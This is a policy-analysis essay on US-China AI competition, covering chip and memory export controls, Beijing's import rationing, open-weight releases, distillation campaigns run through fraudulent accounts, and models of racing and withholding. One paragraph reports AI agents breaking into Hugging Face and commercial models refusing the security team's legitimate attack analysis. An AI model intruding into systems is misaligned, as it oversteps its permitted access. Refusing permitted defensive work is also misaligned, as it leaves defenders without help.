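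The United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China in December 2024. By then Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks, enough for one to two million Huawei chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, after which chip production will depend on Chinese memory and smuggling.

The shortage has already changed Huawei's designs. A chip runs a model in two stages. In prefill, it processes the user's request, which takes a lot of calculation but relatively little memory traffic. In decode, it generates the answer piece by piece and has to reread the model's parameters from memory for each piece. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill and gave it slower but more plentiful memory. It keeps its scarce HBM for the 950DT, whose memory is two and a half times as fast.

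The other bottleneck is lithography. The best machines print very fine lines with extreme ultraviolet light. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, can't buy them, so it exposes the same layer several times with older equipment, and each extra exposure takes time and can introduce errors. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips.

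Flaws also make large chips expensive, because one flaw can ruin a whole die. Suppose, for illustration, that a silicon wafer averages one flaw per five square centimetres. About 26% of dies measuring 665 square millimetres would then have no flaw, compared with 45% of dies measuring 400. Huawei reduced its die size by roughly this much between the 910C and the 950, and Epoch AI thinks it did so to get more usable dies from SMIC. McGuire notes that the 950 has less processing power than the 910C, which is very unusual in this industry.

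However, SMIC could probably print enough dies for Huawei. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecasts that SMIC's advanced factories will process 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, while Huawei needs at most 20,000 to make millions of dies a month. So, roughly speaking, memory limits how many chips China can finish, though lithography still limits how powerful each one is.

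Futurum's *Escape Velocity* is more optimistic about memory and puts China only one generation behind, because SK Hynix shipped HBM3E memory in volume in 2024 and CXMT is shipping equivalents in 2026. Epoch AI puts the lag at two generations. Quantity matters more here than generation, and Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei.

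That ratio should fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese factories expand, but Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from 2.7 times to 9 times over the same period. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia about 200 times Huawei's output from Chinese memory in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. Huawei's output in 2028 would be about 1% of Nvidia's, or roughly 11% if it also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it bought at home.

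Epoch AI also calculates an optimistic case for 2030, in which China uses 18 times as many wafers for HBM as at the end of 2026 and Huawei makes chips equal to 12 to 18 million H100s a year. Huawei's entire output would then be 12 to 18% of what Nvidia should already be making in 2028, a smaller share than China bought of Nvidia's output before the controls. If AGI arrives by 2030, restriction is therefore very unlikely to have given China more compute than open trade would have.

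Forecasts beyond 2030 are much less certain. Huawei is betting on LogicFolding, which stacks layers of processor circuits to fit more transistors into the same area without better lithography. *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that the first phone chip to use the technique is in mass production and, by Huawei's figures, has 53.5% more transistors per unit of area. The first AI chip to use it should follow in 2030. LogicFolding is a good example of a company adopting a new method because of scarcity, although Nvidia, which has no such shortage, reportedly plans to stack its processors two years earlier.

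### Controls on chips and controls on machines

Different export controls push Chinese chip production in opposite directions. A ban on finished chips gives Chinese chipmakers more customers, while a ban on memory or chipmaking machines makes it harder for them to serve those customers.

| What Washington restricts | Compute available in China | China's own chip output |
|---|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | Falls quickly | Rises, if factories can expand |
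| High-bandwidth memory | Falls once stockpiles run out | Falls until Chinese memory makers expand |
| Chipmaking machines | Changes little at first | Grows more slowly for years, though Chinese toolmakers gain customers |

With controls on finished chips, chipmaking machines and memory all in force, Chinese chip output could well be lower than it would have been with none. Without them, SMIC would have better machines and Huawei could buy Korean memory, though both would face competition from Nvidia. The argument that controls built up Huawei is most convincing for a ban on finished chips alone, because banning chips while allowing machine exports would give China both a reason to replace American suppliers and the means to do it.

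McGuire treats controls on chipmaking equipment as the foundation of the policy. In *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, he tells his colleague Mallaby that five companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan make most of the world's advanced chipmaking equipment. He criticizes the Trump administration for not updating the controls, which its predecessor had revised regularly. Regular revision matters because older machines, spare parts and maintenance can help Chinese factories expand.

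Export controls on chipmaking machines can also lead to substitution, since a factory that can't buy from ASML has a reason to work with a Chinese toolmaker. But replacing machines takes longer than switching chips. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

### What scarcity did for efficiency

Restriction could also help Chinese developers by forcing them to get more out of each chip. Mallaby supported the chip controls in 2022 but began to doubt them in early 2025, when DeepSeek produced an impressive model more than two years after the controls began. McGuire replied that a laboratory could still build a good model with relatively few chips then, and that the controls hurt more as training runs get larger. By his figures, the compute needed for a frontier training run has grown by a factor of 4.2 each year since 2018.

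If McGuire is right, the gap between American and Chinese models should be widening. In late 2026 it is about six months, close to its average since 2023. Renting and distillation may have hidden the effect, so the steady gap doesn't refute him, but it gives him little support.

DeepSeek trained R1 on H800 chips, which Nvidia had given slower connections than the H100 to comply with the first controls. The model's success shows that Chinese engineers could do a great deal with American chips that Washington had intended to be less useful, but the failed training run on Huawei hardware suggests that in 2025 they still needed American chips. The famously low cost of DeepSeek's models is also doubtful. Mallaby thinks the company counted only part of the process, and McGuire mentions private guesses of around $500 million.

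*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) looked for wider effects in policy documents, software repositories, scientific papers and patents. After the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted relative to American research towards ways of saving compute, such as compressing models, running them more efficiently and adapting them without retraining every parameter. The study also cites earlier research suggesting that the restrictions encouraged Chinese companies to replace foreign technology with their own.

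For software, Jin and colleagues counted forks, which are copies of a project that developers make to change it. In the weeks around major American policy announcements, forks rose by 0.143 per repository per week for Chinese language-model projects and by 0.012 for American ones, compared with other weeks. That is a difference of one fork per repository about every eight weeks. The difference was largest around controls that directly limited access to compute.

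That pattern is consistent with restriction changing what developers work on, but it doesn't prove that restriction was the cause. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after the October 2022 controls, and interest in language models was growing everywhere. Comparing the two countries removes only the growth they had in common. Forks also measure interest rather than progress. The study doesn't estimate how much more efficient Chinese models became, so it can't show that restriction backfired.

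Anthropic argues that a better method helps most where there are more chips. Suppose, for illustration, that an American laboratory has 16 units of compute and a Chinese one has 1. The Chinese laboratory discovers a method that makes each unit four times as productive. It now has the equivalent of 4 units, which cuts the American advantage from 16 times to 4 times. Then it publishes the method, as Chinese companies often do. The American laboratory adopts it, gets the equivalent of 64 units and is again 16 times ahead. A more efficient method narrows the gap only while the other side lacks it or can't use it as well.

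The example also suggests that chip controls meant to gain time could instead bring the first AGI forward, if scarcity leads Chinese researchers to methods that American laboratories would have found much later. The effect is probably small, because most of the research that Jin and colleagues describe makes existing models cheaper to run or adapt and doesn't make the strongest models more capable.

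### Why Beijing turns away chips it could buy

Beijing now restricts imports of American chips too. In May 2026 it banned imports of some Nvidia chips, Semafor reported. In July Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number of Nvidia H200s to train models, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, but should prefer Chinese chips for running them. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* attributes this account to the technology publication The Information. Chinese chips are further behind in training models than in running them, which probably explains the distinction.

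The policy is expensive for Chinese companies. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, three times as much as a year earlier, while hundreds of thousands of the chips sat in Hong Kong. Chinese companies still want American products. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that American rules allow, with a total list price of over $35 billion.

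In December 2025 McGuire called Beijing's earlier refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" meant to win access to better chips. Washington then approved the H200, and Beijing kept most of those out as well. It may be holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Trump said in November he might allow in two or three years, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. A wish for self-sufficiency explains both refusals more simply, though Beijing may well have both motives.

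Beijing, however, doesn't act as though American controls help it. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that stopping further controls is "very important for China". Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's move to self-sufficiency. Anthropic chose a quotation that suits its case, but the executive's company presumably knows how badly it needs the chips.

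Beijing's rationing undercuts the plan to keep China dependent. It also weakens the argument that an American ban builds up Huawei, because Beijing is already protecting Huawei from Nvidia. Beijing began rationing only after Washington had cut off supplies more than once, so American controls probably helped cause it. But lifting those controls now is unlikely to restore China's trust in American supply.

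The case for withholding finished chips is also somewhat weaker. If Beijing admits only 200,000 H200s, an American ban would block 200,000 chips, not the 3.4 million that exporters asked to sell. American decisions matter more for things that Beijing wants and the United States and its allies control. In late 2026, these are rented compute abroad, high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking machines.

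## How open-weight models and distillation change the calculation

American controls on chips, memory and chipmaking machines work because China can't quickly copy those things. A model is much easier to copy. If its developer publishes the parameters, companies in any country can download them the same day. If the developer keeps them private and sells access, a rival can still train its own model on the original model's answers. Either way, a country can obtain abilities it lacked the chips to develop itself.

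### What a published model gives a rival

An open-weight release gives a rival a working system that nobody can switch off and a starting point for further training. Jin and colleagues compared official releases with versions that outside developers had fine-tuned, or trained further for particular tasks. The best outside versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals on standard tests, though this advantage shrank as models got larger. The rival can also distill the published model into another model without an account that the developer could block.

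Releasing a model's weights doesn't give users the training data, the chips or the next model. Even running a large model takes a lot of hardware. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked AI chips for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. The larger version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss runs on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A small hospital could download either model but could probably run only gpt-oss.

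An American release therefore helps Chinese laboratories only to the extent that it is better than what they already have. If OpenAI published its best model tomorrow, any Chinese laboratory with enough chips would match the American frontier until OpenAI finished its next model. But the open models that American companies publish are much weaker than their closed ones, and often weaker than Chinese open models. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* reports a Stanford analysis in which 22 releases from five Chinese laboratories outranked the best American open model. Chinese developers might still learn a technique from a weaker American model, but they gain little from the model itself.

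### How each country has used the other's models

Meta's Llama models once gave Chinese developers a free starting point. When DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, it also published six smaller models, which it had made by training existing open models, including Llama models, on R1's answers. Meta then reportedly set up "war rooms" of engineers to learn how DeepSeek had built R1, according to *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026).

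Since then, American developers have probably received more than they have given. In September 2025, Alibaba's Qwen overtook Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and 63% of new fine-tuned models there had a Chinese base. Chinese developers' lead in downloads was much smaller. The Decoder reports that they accounted for 17.1% of downloads over the year to August 2025, compared with 15.8% for American developers.

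American companies build products on these models too. Thorbecke reports in *Why China can't quit 'open' AI* that the coding start-up Cursor admitted its Composer 2 model was partly built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz estimated that, among companies that pitch to the firm and use open models, about 80% use Chinese ones. Jin and colleagues found hardly any mention of Chinese models in American patents, but researchers at American companies use them in published work. Companies may therefore prefer not to name them in legal documents.

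This is good evidence that Chinese releases help American start-ups and scientists. It is weaker evidence that they shorten the race to AGI, because the leading American laboratories already have stronger models. Those laboratories could still learn from Chinese training methods. Few cases are documented apart from Meta's reported study of R1, but a laboratory that had copied a competitor's method would have little reason to announce it.

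The US government now encourages American companies to publish open-weight models as well. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 endorsed them, and the Department of Energy has since started an initiative to develop them for science. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, and Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026. Meta released Muse Glimmer in August 2026, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asked the United States to lower its barriers to open models, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched* (2026).

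Researchers have been slow to adopt the American models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that among scientific papers relying on a single model family, 1.9% used Gemma and 0.7% used gpt-oss. Chinese models made up 60.5% of all open-weight use in the papers it examined. American companies are doing better with small models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines, scores 20 on the Artificial Analysis index, the same as a comparable Qwen model. The best Chinese open model scores 47. Competition among small models affects sales and who sets technical standards, but these models won't become AGI.

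### Whether Chinese companies are closing their best models

In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that Chinese laboratories seemed to be moving away from open source and keeping their best models to themselves. Some releases that spring supported this. Alibaba offered Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni only through its own cloud, and Z.ai did the same with GLM-5-Turbo. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributes the shift to a lack of money. Free models win users and prestige, but they don't bring in the money to buy chips, and Chinese laboratories have far less investment than American ones.

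Thorbecke doubted at the time that Alibaba was typical, and later releases suggest she was right. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to paying users on 16 July and published its parameters eleven days later. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are also open. Xiaomi published its MiMo-V2.6 models in September, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). In late 2026, 80,000 Hours still reported that most Chinese companies publish their best models.

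Kimi K3.1 Pro scores highest of the Chinese models that Tom's Hardware compares, and its weights are free to download. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese developers, has changed course and kept Qwen 4 closed, but users seem less impressed by that model. Kimi's developer, Moonshot, may have a better model that it hasn't released.

Chinese laboratories still face financial pressure to close their models. Beijing praises open source in its plans, and President Xi praised it again at the World AI Conference in July 2026, but ChinaTalk found little state money for it. If the laboratories close their models, American developers will lose a free source of systems and ideas. Chinese laboratories will also lose what they now learn from each other, which could hurt them more than the Americans because each has so few chips for its own experiments.

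### Whether openness slows the race or tightens it

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom, a co-author of *Racing to the Precipice*, expected openness to be mostly good in the short term because more people would benefit from AI sooner. But he thought that as developers approached superintelligence, sharing code and methods would keep them close together, and a developer that took time for safety could easily be overtaken. He preferred partial openness, in which outsiders can contribute to a project's safety work and scrutinize its goals.

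Gan finds that openness could instead remove the reason to race, if it is complete. He supposes that every laboratory publishes all its findings about making models more capable as soon as it has them. This would change the incentives.

1. All laboratories now work from the same shared knowledge. A discovery brings every laboratory's AGI forward by the same amount, so none can improve its chance of commercial leadership by working faster.
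2. Each laboratory weighs the full danger of its research against the gain. Three separate laboratories would each count only a third of the danger they add. With shared knowledge, a laboratory's extra research is also only a third as effective at bringing its own AGI forward, so the gain shrinks to match the danger.

The laboratories then slow to the pace a common rule would set, and takeoff lasts 69 months instead of 18. The full effect requires both changes. If speed no longer affected who won but the laboratories kept their findings private, takeoff would last about 55 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 12%, twice as high as with complete openness.

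In practice, laboratories do not share everything they learn as soon as they learn it. A laboratory that delays publication has a head start until it publishes, and in Gan's model a six-month head start improves its odds against a rival by 57%, which restores much of the incentive to race. Moonshot's eleven-day delay would improve its odds by less than 3%, but Moonshot published a finished model, not everything it had learned while making it. Laboratories also have the same reason as before to race on research they never publish. Gan adds that his model does not account for published findings reaching foreign rivals.

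Gan and Bostrom can therefore both be right. Partial openness helps followers catch up but still rewards getting ahead, so it produces the close race that Bostrom feared. For much the same reason, Goldstein and Salib rejected a plan for the two countries to share models, since either government could secretly keep a better one. The present arrangement is far from Gan's ideal. Chinese companies publish most of their models while American companies keep their best ones closed, so the American companies can use Chinese discoveries and still race to stay ahead.

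His result also assumes that publishing costs a laboratory nothing. In practice, a company that gave away every discovery would struggle to raise money for its next training run. That might slow the race too, but mainly by leaving research to companies rich enough to fund it from their other businesses.

### Whom withholding a model delays

Commey starts later, when a laboratory has already built a model that could be used for good or harm. Keeping the model private delays only people who can't get something equivalent elsewhere. A foreign intelligence agency might steal the model, distil it or build its own. The volunteers who maintain widely used software probably can't, so secrecy could delay these defenders longer than the attackers it was meant to stop.

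The model gives each group a rate, λ, at which it finds a substitute. The average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance that the group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Publication helps the group only in that case. If the model is worth q to the group, publication therefore adds q × e^(−λt) to what it can be expected to have at time t. Writing S for sophisticated attackers and D for defenders, publication adds more to the defenders when

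q_D / q_S > e^(−(λ_S − λ_D)t)

Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for the attackers and 0.70 for the defenders. The table also includes casual attackers, who have almost no other way to get a capable model.

| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Chance of having none after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 1.05 years | 39% |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% |
| Casual attackers | Very long | Nearly 100% |

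After one year, the right side of the condition is e^(−0.25), or 0.78, so publication adds more to the defenders as long as the model is at least 78% as useful to them as to the sophisticated attackers. With Commey's values of 0.95 and 1.10, it is 86% as useful, and the defenders gain slightly more, 0.47 against 0.43. But if attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, publication adds 3.7 times as much to the attackers as to the defenders.

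A laboratory that meets the condition may still be wrong to publish, because casual attackers gain the most and nobody can recall the model afterwards. With the illustrative values, the best policy is to give selected defenders access for about 1.7 years and then publish with safeguards. Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate publication with safeguards was best in 44% of them, early access for defenders in 31%, permanent control in 18% and publication with minimal safeguards in 7%. When he widened the range of assumptions, permanent control was best in 32%. Nobody has measured the real rates, so these percentages reflect the assumptions tested and don't measure how likely publishing is to be right.

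The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much American companies gain by keeping their best models closed. If a Chinese laboratory needs six months on average to match a new American model, a rate of 2 per year, there is an 85% chance that it still has no equivalent after one month, but only a 14% chance after a year. Withholding a model's parameters therefore helps preserve the American lead at first but has very little effect after a year. For someone who thinks a few months of lead could decide the race, this is a strong reason to keep the newest models closed, but hardly a reason to keep last year's models closed.

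The Hugging Face incident shows how closed models can fail defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company, its security team tried to analyse the attack with commercial American models. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the evidence contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open model that it ran on its own machines. As Commey notes, this is a single case, and it doesn't show how often such refusals happen.

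### What is known about distillation

A rival can learn from a model's answers even if the model's parameters are private. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It traced more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google also condemned the practice.

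The US government took up the accusation. The White House science office issued a memo, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill against distillation attacks. In July, Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened sanctions. In September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, also named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, and described distillation as the core of Chinese companies' development strategy. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation.

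Chinese regulators told American officials in July that distillation is a standard technique and that they were open to acting if it amounted to theft. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that Beijing also warned of countermeasures if Washington tried to constrain Chinese models.

The laboratories have a commercial interest in these accusations, and officials want to defend the export controls. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, an article in The Straits Times. It found that Chinese companies and universities commonly train models on answers from American models and often say so. In a 2024 paper, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and used the resulting 10,750 examples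 to train a Qwen model further. Most of these projects involve small models for particular tasks, so the documents show that distillation is widespread but not that it produced China's best models.

Arbel and Tokson also mention that DeepSeek's V3 repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT. This may be because DeepSeek deliberately trained V3 on ChatGPT's answers, but the training data could also have included some of the many ChatGPT conversations that people post online.

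*The Distillation Game* (2026) measured how much a small model can gain from training on American models' answers. The researchers trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on worked solutions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, then tested it on an easy and a hard set of mathematics problems.

| Training | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
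| Questions and final answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Worked solutions from American models | 52% to 55% | 12% to 16% |

The worked solutions made an enormous difference on easy problems, but on hard ones they added at most five percentage points to what the model had gained from questions and final answers alone. Kimi K3 is nearly a thousand times as large, however, and a model of that size might learn much more from a hard example.

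The ability to do long tasks may be harder to copy. American laboratories increasingly train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and learns from its successes and failures. A distilled model that only imitates finished results doesn't learn how to recover from mistakes, and its small errors add up over a long task. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) explains that a distilled model can therefore come close to the original's benchmark scores without being as reliable. If so, the measured gap of six months understates how far behind Chinese models are at long, independent work, which matters a good deal for AGI. The paper says the evidence is too recent to settle how well distillation works.

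### How much of the gap distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. The Institute for Progress's figures imply that distillation narrows the gap by about six and a half months, and the nine-month forecast that Tom's Hardware mentions implies three to six months.

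These estimates depend heavily on assumptions, and Anthropic's figures give some reason to doubt them. DeepSeek, whose R1 did most to convince Americans that China had caught up, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges that Anthropic reported. DeepSeek may have relied more on OpenAI's models, and a few well-chosen answers can be more useful than millions of ordinary ones. Still, the exchange counts don't match the common impression of which laboratories have done best. Distillation probably explains some months of China's progress, but nobody outside the companies has shown how many.

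A better test of distillation's importance may come in 2027. American companies have tightened their defences and now hide more of their models' reasoning, which is reportedly causing DeepSeek problems. If distillation matters as much as US officials believe, Chinese models should fall further behind. But the November rule on remote access took effect at about the same time, so it will be hard to tell whether the defences or the rule caused any change.

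Rivals also learn from a new model without copying its answers. The legal scholars Arbel and Tokson point to OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release proved that a model could do much better by reasoning at length before it answered. Competitors then knew what to aim for, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Arbel and Tokson argue that the faster the leader advances, the faster its competitors follow. They acknowledge that some leads have lasted for decades, as in advanced lithography and stealth aircraft, but those leads depend on factories and practical skills that are hard to copy. This is a good reason to expect American controls on machines to last longer than an American lead in models.

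Distillation and imitation help a laboratory catch up much more than they help it take the lead. The Shanghai researchers who trained Qwen on o1's answers warned that too much distillation leaves developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. A Chinese laboratory that relied on distillation would stay close behind the American frontier but would have trouble passing it. Distillation would therefore bring the first AGI forward only if American companies sped up in response, or if a Chinese company spent the time and money it saved on original research.

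### What chip controls can still do

Distillation gets around chip controls because most of the heavy computation happens on American chips in American data centres. A former Alibaba engineer explained to Reuters that a Chinese team can ask an American model a difficult question once and use the answer many times. This saves the compute the team would need to find the answer itself.

Anthropic replies that large-scale distillation also takes advanced chips, so chip controls limit it too. This is partly true, because the student model still needs training and reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute. But laboratories distil to save compute, so although the controls make distillation somewhat harder, they also make it more attractive relative to research that needs more chips.

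Chip export controls work better as a limit on how many copies of a model Chinese companies can run. If American compute is six times China's, American companies can run six copies of a published model for every Chinese copy. The roughly 80,000 H200s that Nvidia seems to have delivered could support about 1,250 installations of a model as large as Kimi K3, at 64 chips each. The number of copies will matter more as AI systems do more of the research. A Chinese open model could therefore help the American side more than the Chinese side, at least where American companies are willing to use it.

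Chip controls do much less to prevent small-scale misuse. Commey cites UK AI Security Institute estimates of the cost of running a model for 100 million tokens, or pieces of text, in a simulated cyberattack. At advertised prices, this was about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The models aren't equally good at the task, and a real attack has other costs. But at these prices, no realistic limit on China's chip supply would keep a criminal group from using a capable model once it is public.

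The US government can act on distillation more directly. Anthropic wants Congress to state clearly that distillation attacks are illegal, and wants American labs to be able to share information about them with each other and the government. This would cost less than a trade restriction, though stricter account checks would inconvenience honest customers. American companies could stop most distillation by keeping their strongest models for internal use, but that would hide American progress from the Chinese government. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden models make a joint slowdown harder to sustain, so protecting the American lead this way could make an agreement less likely.

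### Irrevocable release and concentrated power

A company that sells access to a model can watch for misuse, correct faults and withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous, but it can't do this for copies people have downloaded after it publishes the parameters. Anyone can also remove the safeguards from a downloaded copy, though Commey argues that they are still worth having because many casual users won't take the trouble. The case against publishing gets stronger as models improve, because publishing a model that can write malware does limited harm, while publishing one that could escape human control might be impossible to correct.

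Supporters of open models answer that closed ones concentrate power. A few companies decide who may use the best systems and on what terms, and a government could take over that control. Thorbecke calls open source an antidote to this concentration. Commey lists surveillance, unfair refusals, sudden withdrawal and political capture among the risks of controlled access. Bostrom also thought openness made a small group less likely to keep the benefits of AI for itself. Rendall and colleagues object to an American monopoly on superintelligence on similar grounds.

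Open models are only a partial remedy for concentrated power, because running a large one at scale takes thousands of chips. If everyone had the same weights, power would pass to the owners of the largest data centres, most of which are American. Open models do protect users against being cut off and give small countries and companies a choice of supplier, but they would do much less to restrain a government or company that could run a hundred times as many copies as anyone else.

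The strongest objection to publishing model weights concerns models close to AGI. If Washington and Beijing agreed to stop at some level of capability after a company in either country had published a model just below it, other countries and private groups could continue training from that model. The two governments couldn't recall the copies, so they would have to rely on finding and limiting the large data centres that such training needs. An agreement to end the race would therefore have to cover publishing the most capable models, and the governments would have to reach it before a company published one.
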